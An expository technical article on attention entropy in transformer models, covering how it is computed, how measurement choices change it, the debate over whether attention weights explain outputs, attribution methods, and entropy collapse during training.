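# Attention entropy in transformer models: what it reveals about behavior and whether it can be used to change it

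## What attention entropy measures

Attention entropy measures how widely a transformer spreads its attention over its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Within each layer, the attention mechanism carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the update. The entropy of these weights is close to zero when almost all the weight falls on one token (sharp attention) and highest when the weight is spread evenly across the input (diffuse attention).

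A model computes its attention weights anyway, so recording their entropy takes almost no extra computation. Researchers have tried to use it to predict whether an answer is wrong or whether a model is repeating memorized training data. A simple adjustment can also raise or lower the entropy, which might offer a way to change what a model does. How far either use can go depends on what entropy measures, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how attention works.

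### One attention head

The unit of attention is the head. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value vector. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. The results are the attention logits, which can be any real numbers. A function called softmax then turns the logits a₁, …, aₙ into attention weights:

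pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The head's output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the value vectors contain the information that the head combines. In models that write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) write the layer's output as the sum of the heads' outputs after each is multiplied by another learned matrix. A large language model can have a thousand heads or more. Each head produces one row of attention weights for every token in the text, and entropy is a property of a single row.

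### The entropy of a row

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the same formula applies to them, although nobody draws a token at random:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token holds all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it evenly. The table shows the weights softmax produces from a row of four logits (4, 2, 1 and 0), before and after every logit is halved. Halving the logits is called raising the attention temperature to 2.

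| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of token A (logit 4) | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Weight of token B (logit 2) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Weight of token C (logit 1) | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Weight of token D (logit 0) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| Share of the maximum (ln 4 = 1.39) | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 0.35 | 0.91 |

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Some papers, including *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023), use base 2, which gives the first row of weights an entropy of 0.86 bits rather than 0.60 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy in nats gives a figure that is easier to picture, the number of tokens that would have the same entropy if they shared the weight evenly. This number is about 1.8 at temperature 1 and about 3 at temperature 2.

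The last line of the table gives a variant, −ln Σᵢ pᵢ², where the sum is the probability that two independent draws from the weights pick the same token. It has the same minimum and maximum as Shannon's entropy, but the largest weights dominate it, so it is lower for any row in between. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant, so its values are not on the same scale as those from papers that use Shannon's formula.

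### What temperature does to entropy

Attention temperature (τ) is the number that the logits are divided by before softmax. It is separate from sampling temperature, which affects the choice of output words. Values of τ above 1 flatten the attention, and values below 1 sharpen it. At τ = 0.5, the four logits in the example give an entropy of only 0.11.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, prove that this always goes the same way. They first differentiate a single weight with respect to temperature and obtain pᵢ(ā − aᵢ)/τ², where ā is the average logit under the current weights. A token with an above-average logit loses weight as the temperature rises, and a token with a below-average logit gains it. Putting this into the entropy formula makes most terms cancel, and what remains is

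dH/dτ = Var(logits) / τ³

The variance is again taken under the current weights. It cannot be negative, so the entropy rises with temperature unless all the logits are equal and the row is already uniform. *Jeva* (2026) separately derives the same formula, and *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) gives an equivalent one in terms of the inverse temperature.

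The formula also gives the size of the effect, which varies widely between rows. In the example, entropy rises at a rate of 0.90 per unit of temperature when τ is 1 and 0.25 when τ is 2. A row with logits 20, 0, 0 and 0 hardly responds because the top token holds practically all the weight, so the variance under the weights is close to zero. Doubling the temperature leaves its entropy below 0.01. A single temperature setting for a whole model will therefore flatten some heads substantially and leave others almost unchanged.

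The theorem holds for fixed logits. Raising the temperature throughout a model changes the vectors that the first layer passes to the second, which computes new queries and keys from them, and so new logits. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the entropy of a head in the twentieth layer will rise, and any claim that it did has to rest on a measurement.

### Choices that change the number

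Two groups can report "attention entropy" for the same model on the same text and get very different figures. Much of the difference comes from how they combine heads. Suppose one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all of it on token B. Each head has an entropy of 0, so the average of their entropies is also 0. Averaging the weights first gives a row split evenly between the two tokens, with an entropy of 0.69. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) includes a proof that averaging first always gives the higher figure unless the heads are identical. Averaging over inputs causes the same problem, as Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer for tabular data.

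In practice the order sometimes makes little difference. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, tried both orders with a model that marks the region of an image to which a question refers. They used entropy to decide when the model should reason step by step before answering. Averaging the weights first gave a threshold of 6.21 nats and an accuracy of 64.0 percent on test images, measured by the overlap between the marked region and the true one. Averaging the entropies gave 6.16 nats and 64.1 percent. The results are probably close because attention near this threshold is so diffuse that the two entropies can't differ much, since the maximum for the 900 image tokens is 6.80 nats. The order matters most when sharp heads disagree with one another, as in the example of tokens A and B.

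*Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) describes a procedure that departs further from the plain definition, averaging the weights over heads and then applying softmax a second time. Softmax flattens numbers that all lie between 0 and 1. On the row with entropy 0.60, the second pass alone would raise the entropy to 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.39. Absolute values from this procedure are therefore a poor measure of how sharp the underlying attention was.

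Each head also has one row per token in the text, so researchers must choose how to pool the rows. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the mean, maximum and minimum over rows as inputs to a detector of wrong answers. In most of their tests, the choice changed the detector's score by at most three points out of 100. For one model on medical exam questions, however, the score was 95 with the mean, 87 with the maximum and 73 with the minimum.

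The choice of which tokens to include matters even more. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average entropy of 1.21 nats for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on ordinary web text. Leaving out the first token raises the average to 2.61 nats. The first token acts as an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of the attention weight though it carries little meaning. The same model can therefore appear sharply focused when the first token is included and rather diffuse when it is left out, with no change in its behavior. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by computing weights over the image tokens only.

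The maximum entropy, ln n for n tokens, is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000, so raw entropies from inputs of different lengths are hard to compare. The maximum also varies within a single text, because each token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The common remedy is to divide each entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens that can be attended to, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues needed this to compare two datasets, one with 4 blocks of features and one with 35, because their raw maximums differ by a factor of about 2.6.

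Normalization, though, can make a head seem sharper in a longer text when its raw entropy hasn't changed. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens scores 0.50 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.25 in one of 10,000, because the maximum possible entropy grows with the length of the text. Both measures are valid, but raw entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention, while normalized entropy measures that spread relative to the maximum. The higher maximum in long contexts doesn't show whether attention actually becomes more diffuse there.

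One sensible approach is to repeat an analysis under several definitions of attention entropy and keep the findings that hold under all of them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models in training, using raw, normalized and truncated versions of the entropy. Under every version, low-entropy tokens drew on fewer positions in the text than high-entropy tokens did. The distance to those positions varied by version, so none of the paper's conclusions depend on distance.

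### What entropy leaves out

Entropy does not depend on the order of the weights. If the four logits in the example are assigned to the tokens in reverse order, D instead of A receives 0.83 of the weight and the entropy is still 0.60, but the head's output may be completely different. For the same reason, entropy does not measure distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs it with a measure of spatial reach, because a head can attend only to nearby image patches and still spread its weight over all of those patches.

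Attention focused on the wrong part of a picture can have exactly the same entropy as attention focused on the right part. Cho and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of confidence, which usually works, but they also describe cases in which the model focuses sharply on the wrong part. Because the entropy is low, their method skips the reasoning step, and the model answers incorrectly. Forcing the model to reason did not correct its answers in those cases.

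Attention entropy also does not account for the value vectors. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output, and value vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between its value vector and the output. On this measure, the first token in Llama 3.1 8B, which receives 71 percent of the attention on average, accounts for 14 percent of the output. Among the remaining tokens, attention weight alone explains 45 percent of the variance in contribution, while weight and angle together explain 83 percent.

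Entropy computed from tokens' contributions to a head's output is higher than attention entropy when the first token is included (1.79 nats against 1.21) but lower when it is excluded (2.27 against 2.61). Attention entropy can therefore understate or overstate how spread out the contributions are, and a low value does not establish that the output depends on few tokens.

Attention entropy is also distinct from the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how unsure the model is about its next word. Li and colleagues compared the two over 97,995 tokens of generated text and found a correlation of −0.19. A model can be unsure of the next word while attending to a single premise, or certain of it while attending to the whole passage.

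### Signal and lever

Researchers use attention entropy in two ways, which call for different evidence. They record it to predict what a model will do or to tell whether the model has gone wrong. They also change it, making attention sharper or more diffuse to alter the model's behavior.

A signal has to be predictive on data that was not used to build the detector. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ostmeier and colleagues report that their detector of wrong answers averages 0.88 on new questions from the dataset it was trained on and 0.76 on questions from other datasets. The second test is out-of-distribution, meaning it uses a kind of data the detector has not seen. It better indicates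 how the detector would perform in real use, where nobody controls what people ask.

A signal may predict well only because it tracks something simpler, so the obvious alternatives have to be ruled out. Cho and colleagues found that entropy predicted whether step-by-step reasoning would help on a given image, with an AUROC of 0.87. Large objects naturally draw attention over more of the picture, so entropy might have been just a proxy for object size. But the rank correlation between entropy and the benefit of reasoning fell only from 0.60 to 0.57 when they controlled for the size of the target, so size explains little of the relationship.

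These findings don't show that attention entropy causes the behavior it predicts, so changing the entropy might not change the behavior. Cho and colleagues used entropy to improve their model's accuracy, but they did it by changing the prompt, not by intervening on attention directly. Their result supports using entropy as a signal, but it doesn't show whether directly changing entropy would change the model's behavior.

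Showing that entropy can be used to change behavior requires a controlled experiment that changes the entropy of certain heads, keeps the input and the rest of the model the same, and compares the behavior with that of the unmodified model. The result is still ambiguous, because changing the entropy of a row also changes its weights, and with them the head's output. If a higher attention temperature makes a model fail to recall a fact, the cause may be the wider spread of attention itself or the reduced weight on one crucial token. Shuffling the weights among the tokens is a useful comparison because it changes the output but not the entropy. If shuffling does the same damage, the wider spread probably wasn't the cause.

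Ablation, which means removing a component to see what depends on it, tests only whether a head matters. Gupta and colleagues show that entropy is not enough to determine even this. In the first layer of their model, on a task of the form a × b + c, two heads were equally sharp, each with a normalized entropy of 0.22. Removing one shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer on that task, while removing the other had almost no effect.

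## Tests of whether attention weights explain outputs

Attention entropy summarizes a row of attention weights, so whether it can help explain a model's output depends on whether the weights can. By 2019, researchers often displayed the weights as heatmaps, shading each word by the attention it received, and took the darkest words to be the reason for the output. Several groups then tested this interpretation by comparing the weights with other measures of importance, replacing the weights with different ones, and removing the inputs that received the most attention.

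Most of these early experiments used recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each position. Most of these networks read in both directions, so any hidden state could contain information from the whole text. An attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the model classified the text from the weighted sum. Each output used a single row of weights, so researchers did not have to decide how to combine attention heads.

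### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains an output, the most attended words should also be the most important by other measures. They used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

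The tasks included classifying film reviews, identifying diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles. Attention's average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, and its average correlation with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Part of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking by importance is close to arbitrary. But the same noise would affect the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out, and on nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

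Attention's correlation with the gradient was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the way a recurrent network mixes information across words. If the hidden state at the word "waste" also carries information from the rest of a review, a large weight there does not show that the word itself mattered.

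In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether the attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the rest of the model, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers had five or ten classes.

Some of these models attended over the sentences of a document, typically ten or fewer. Removing the most attended sentence had more effect than removing a random one. On one dataset, it changed the predicted class of 9.2 percent of documents, compared with 1.8 percent for a random sentence. Across the four datasets, however, 84 to 90 percent of documents kept their predicted class whichever of the two sentences was removed.

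Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights identify the group of items most important to a model's decision. They removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this with items ranked by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random order, so the weights contained some information about importance.

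In the models that attended over individual words, softmax typically put large weights on only a few of the hundreds of words in a text, yet the predicted class often changed only after a large fraction of the words had been removed. The model could often reach the same decision without the few heavily weighted words, even though low entropy would suggest that it relied on them. This does not prove that the model ignored those words, because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several places, any one of which is enough to classify it.

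The encoder also affected how many removals were needed. Fewer were needed when it mixed only neighboring words, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking matched or outperformed the gradient ranking.

### Different weights, same output

If attention explains an output, changing the weights should also change the output. Jain and Wallace tested this by randomly shuffling each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Many other texts gave similar results, even when a single word had a large weight. Shuffling does not change entropy, so these models produced nearly the same output when attention was equally concentrated on arbitrary words instead of relevant ones.

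They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two rows of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and ln 2, about 0.69, for rows with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

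Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for sharp attention to be harder to replace without changing the prediction, and many texts with a high maximum weight still had a very different alternative. Patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention did change the prediction for them, probably because a few words in the hospital notes strongly indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged, so no single model had to produce all the alternatives. With a yes-or-no output and an average of 179 words in a film review, many combinations of weights will give the same answer. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the model's attention layer might be unlikely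 to produce the weights they found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models, which they called adversaries, to match the original model's predictions with attention as different as possible. For each text, training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions of the adversary (a) and the original model (b). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much that divergence counts.

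On film reviews, the attention of one such adversarial model had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original model's, close to the maximum. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. This supports Jain and Wallace's main point under stricter conditions. On most datasets, though, moving attention this far changed individual predictions more than expected from the text-by-text search.

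Attention weights can also vary between training runs without an adversary. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of a model from different random starting values, the weights hardly varied on single sentences from film reviews, but they varied considerably for patients without diabetes. An adversary's ability to find different weights for those patients therefore means less.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also changed entropy directly. They trained models with uniform attention weights, which have the highest possible entropy, and compared them with models that learned their own weights. Uniform weights lowered F1 by less than one point out of 100 on the film-review sentences and two collections of news and discussion posts, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on the other three datasets. If a model barely needs attention, changing the weights should have little effect, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped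 the news and discussion datasets from their later tests. The models with uniform attention could adapt to it because they had it throughout training. A trained model switched to uniform attention might do much worse.

### What the trained weights contain

The most favorable evidence for attention weights as explanations came from using them in a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word independently of its neighbors and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If the original attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help this classifier. The table gives the F1 scores.

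| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original model, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
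| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were far less useful on three of the four. The exception was the anemia dataset, where the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's. On film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original model, but the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform weights.

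Ordinary training produces attention weights that contain real information about which words matter for the task, and alternative weights that give the same predictions often lack it. But weights can be useful to a second model without describing how the first one reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and caution against treating it as the only faithful explanation. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that researchers can even train a model to put little attention on inputs that it still uses.

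Moving attention weight between words often changed the prediction little, partly because all the words in a text can end up with roughly the same influence on it, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022). In experiments, training the network to keep each hidden state closer to its own word made attention more faithful. Training for sparser attention, which generally has lower entropy and is easier to read as an explanation, made it less faithful, and the weights agreed less well with other measures of importance.

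### Weighting attention by the value vectors

In a transformer, attention weights also leave out the value vectors. To take the length of these vectors into account, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure a token's contribution as

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The double bars stand for the length of the vector.

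They applied this measure to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing the weights on the separator had little effect on BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The short vectors largely cancel the large weights, so the separator adds little to the output. The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06).

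BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weight was almost unrelated to rarity (0.06), so a heatmap of attention weights would not show this effect.

The correction also helped on a task with a known answer. In a model that translates German into English, attention roughly indicates which German word corresponds to which English one. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched words by the largest attention weight, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 percent. Matching by the largest weighted vector reduced it to 25.0 percent. GIZA++, a program built for aligning words, had an error rate of 21.0 percent.

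The same correction can change entropy a great deal. For example, a row with weights of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.60 nats. If the first token's vector is a tenth as long as the others, its share of the total contribution falls to 0.33, and the entropy of the four shares is 1.22 nats. The head's output then draws on several tokens even though its attention is sharp.

Length is still an incomplete correction because it ignores the angle, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone include in their measure. Both measures describe only what a head produces. Testing whether the rest of the model uses that output requires an intervention.

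### Moving attention in language models

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, presents the 2019 experiments as one reason the field moved from inspecting attention to intervening on heads. But those experiments tested classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied the same question in transformers that generate text. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

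Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that function words and punctuation help a model retain context by carrying information along the text. If this works through attention, giving these tokens more attention should help. They added a constant δ to the attention logits of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, this multiplies a token's weight by e^δ before the row is rescaled to sum to 1.

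At the highest setting, δ = 2, the multiplier is 7.4. The measured increase in attention was much smaller, 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B. For fixed logits, an increase this small would occur only if these tokens already held about four-fifths of the weight. Later layers may also have offset part of the change.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model is doing but doesn't determine it.

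The experiment only modestly supports such a broad conclusion. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, so attention may not have shifted at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where an improvement would have mattered most. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. The largest drop for LLaMA-3B came at δ = 0.1, which can raise a weight by at most 11 percent if the logits are otherwise fixed, so the drop could easily be noise. The paper reports effects in percentage points of "degradation", which it formally defines as the fall in attention with distance, and it is unclear how well this measures the quality of the models' predictions.

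The models were also small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and processed no more than 512 tokens at a time. Because every head received the same bias, harm in some heads could have canceled a benefit in others.

Function words did seem to matter in other ways. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at clause boundaries, the probability that GPT-2 gave to a target word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007. When they inserted random content words, it fell by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector for it, whereas extra attention to an existing token barely changes that token's information. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

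They also tested whether the decline of attention with distance predicts how well a model retrieves information. A token 80 positions back received on average 90 percent less attention than one 5 positions back in LLaMA-1B, and 82 percent less in OPT-1.3B. The retrieval task presented four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and a model succeeded if it ranked the correct name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent.

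Attention declined less in OPT-1.3B, which also retrieved better, as one would expect if attention decay predicted retrieval. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless present this gap as their best evidence that it does not. Comparing distances within each model supports their view better. Both models succeeded in only about 36 percent of trials at a distance of 10 tokens and improved as the distance grew, even though attention declined. But a longer distance also put more space between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart, so the experiment leaves open whether attention decay predicts retrieval.

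### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads gives equal weight to heads that follow the relevant text and heads that do not. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) replaced the average with a learned combination. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each token, sentence or passage in a prompt influenced the response.

They first measured the influence directly. They removed random parts of a prompt, each with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to them, and recorded how likely the model still was to generate the same response. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, at a cost of about 64,000 runs of the model. AT2 then gives each part s of the prompt a score,

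score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s while the model writes the response, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the total score of the parts left in the prompt correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original response. The coefficients then work on new prompts without further ablations.

One example is a question about the shortest field goal a player kicked in a football game. When the model listed the lengths of his three field goals, one head in layer 19 attended to exactly those numbers in the match report, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. An average counts all three heads equally, whereas AT2 can give the first a large coefficient and the others coefficients near zero.

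Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much less likely the response became when they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 beat gradients and averaged attention. It roughly matched a method that needs at least 32 ablations for every new prompt, and it took less than half as long as a single run of the model.

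Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked well. That model's attention weights contained useful information that averaging obscured. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so AT2 does not seem to need examples of the exact task. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to keep only the highest-scoring passages of a prompt, the models gave better answers to questions that required combining information from two passages.

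AT2 adds up separate effects, so it can miss passages that matter only in combination. Attention is also an imperfect guide to which words a model writes, because a model that could write either "cat" or "dog" will probably attend to text relevant to both. AT2 predicts the effect of removing a passage from the prompt, not the effect of a small change in attention, so its success is compatible with Dangal and Shakya's finding that extra attention to function words brought little benefit.

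### Consequences for entropy

Entropy summarizes attention weights, so it shares their weaknesses as explanations. Low entropy can show that a head concentrated its attention, but not that the model relied on few inputs or needed that particular focus.

Attention entropy can be useful for predicting a model's behavior even if it doesn't explain that behavior well. To detect wrong answers, for instance, it only has to differ reliably between right and wrong ones. AT2 suggests that such a detector should treat each head as a separate input and learn from measured outcomes how much to count it. Averaging entropy over a whole model can also hide large differences between layers. Dangal and Shakya found that entropy in OPT-1.3B fell from 3.91 nats in the first layer to 0.79 in the twenty-third. In LLaMA-1B, it rose from 0.91 nats in layer 3 to 2.25 in layer 8, then fell to 1.02 in layer 14.

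Different experiments are needed to show that entropy can be used to change a model's behavior. Shuffling the attention weights leaves entropy unchanged, and a bias toward function words can raise or lower it, depending on how attention was distributed before. Of the tests described here, only the one with uniform weights set entropy to a known value, and it did so from the start of training.

A predictor based on correlation can also stop working when the model changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models whose attention differed substantially from the original model's while their predictions stayed nearly the same. Further training could shift a model's attention entropy in the same way, so a detector built for one version needs retesting on the next.

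## Attention entropy during training

In a trained model, attention entropy varies only with the input. During training, the model's parameters also change, and entropy can drift over thousands of steps. In some runs it falls almost to zero because nearly every attention row puts all its weight on a single token. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Around the same time, the training loss often starts to oscillate or diverge (climb without coming back down). If collapse causes this instability, keeping entropy up should keep training stable.

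### The link between collapse and instability

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023), Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues tracked entropy in models for image classification, translation, speech recognition and language modeling. In a vision transformer, sharp dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

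They also proved a lower bound on entropy. Let W_Q and W_K be a head's query and key matrices, X the matrix of token vectors, and T the number of tokens. The double bars stand for the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector. With

s = ‖W_K W_Qᵀ‖ · ‖X Xᵀ‖ and β = exp(−s √(T/(T−1)))

every row of attention weights satisfies

H ≥ ln(1 + (T−1)β) + s √(T(T−1)) β / (1 + (T−1)β)

In the proof, the lowest entropy that logits of limited total size can produce comes from a row with one high logit and all the others equal and slightly negative. For 100 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 4.61 nats, the bound is 2.48 nats at s = 5 and only 0.05 at s = 10. Modest growth in the query and key weights can therefore remove nearly all the protection against collapse, although entropy can still stay high when the weights are large.

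*Learning Less Is More* (2026) gives a bound in the other direction. For one of N tokens to hold at least 1 − ε of the weight, the highest and lowest logits must differ by at least ln((N−1)(1−ε)/ε). For one of 1,000 tokens to hold 99 percent of the weight, the gap must be at least 11.5. Attention can't collapse until this gap has grown, so the paper proposes slowing the growth of queries and keys in the upper layers, where, it argues, early sharpening harms language models.

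Zhai and colleagues instead control the size of the weights with a method called σReparam. It replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / ‖W‖) W

where γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of the new matrix is simply γ. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the update of each weight separately, can otherwise increase the norm faster in wider layers. σReparam removes this dependence on width without limiting which matrices the model can learn.

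They tested σReparam on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup (a gradual initial rise in the learning rate). The ordinary vision transformer diverged in seven of the eight. With σReparam, all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4 percent, even without the layer normalization that usually steadies training. Fixing the norm without the learned γ also kept training stable, but accuracy was only 69.8 percent.

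The translation experiments used models with up to 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers. The table shows how many runs out of three failed for post-LN, a standard design, and for DeepNorm, which is intended for very deep models.

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
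| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

σReparam's added stability came with lower translation scores. At 100 layers, its three runs averaged 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while the one DeepNorm run that did not fail scored 29.2.

These results show that σReparam helps, but they don't isolate the effect of entropy, because the method changes every linear layer, not just the queries and keys. Entropy collapse also isn't the only source of instability. When Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers without labels, some runs became unstable because of large gradients in the early layers. Freezing the layer that encodes image patches prevented that problem, but the models could still undergo entropy collapse.

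### Does collapse cause the instability?

In the paper's most direct test, Zhai and colleagues trained a vision transformer normally, then cut the attention temperature from 1 to 0.1 in every layer. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, entropy in the first layer dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they made the cut at epoch 50 instead, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one.

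Lowering the temperature below 0.15 at epoch 10 destabilized training, but the model recovered when the temperature stayed above 0.16. Raising it to 100 hurt accuracy without destabilizing training, so a sudden disturbance alone was not enough to cause instability.

This is evidence that forcing attention to sharpen can destabilize training. But a temperature of 0.1 also makes the logits ten times as sensitive to every weight update. These larger effective steps could cause the instability, and low entropy could be a separate effect of the lower temperature. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

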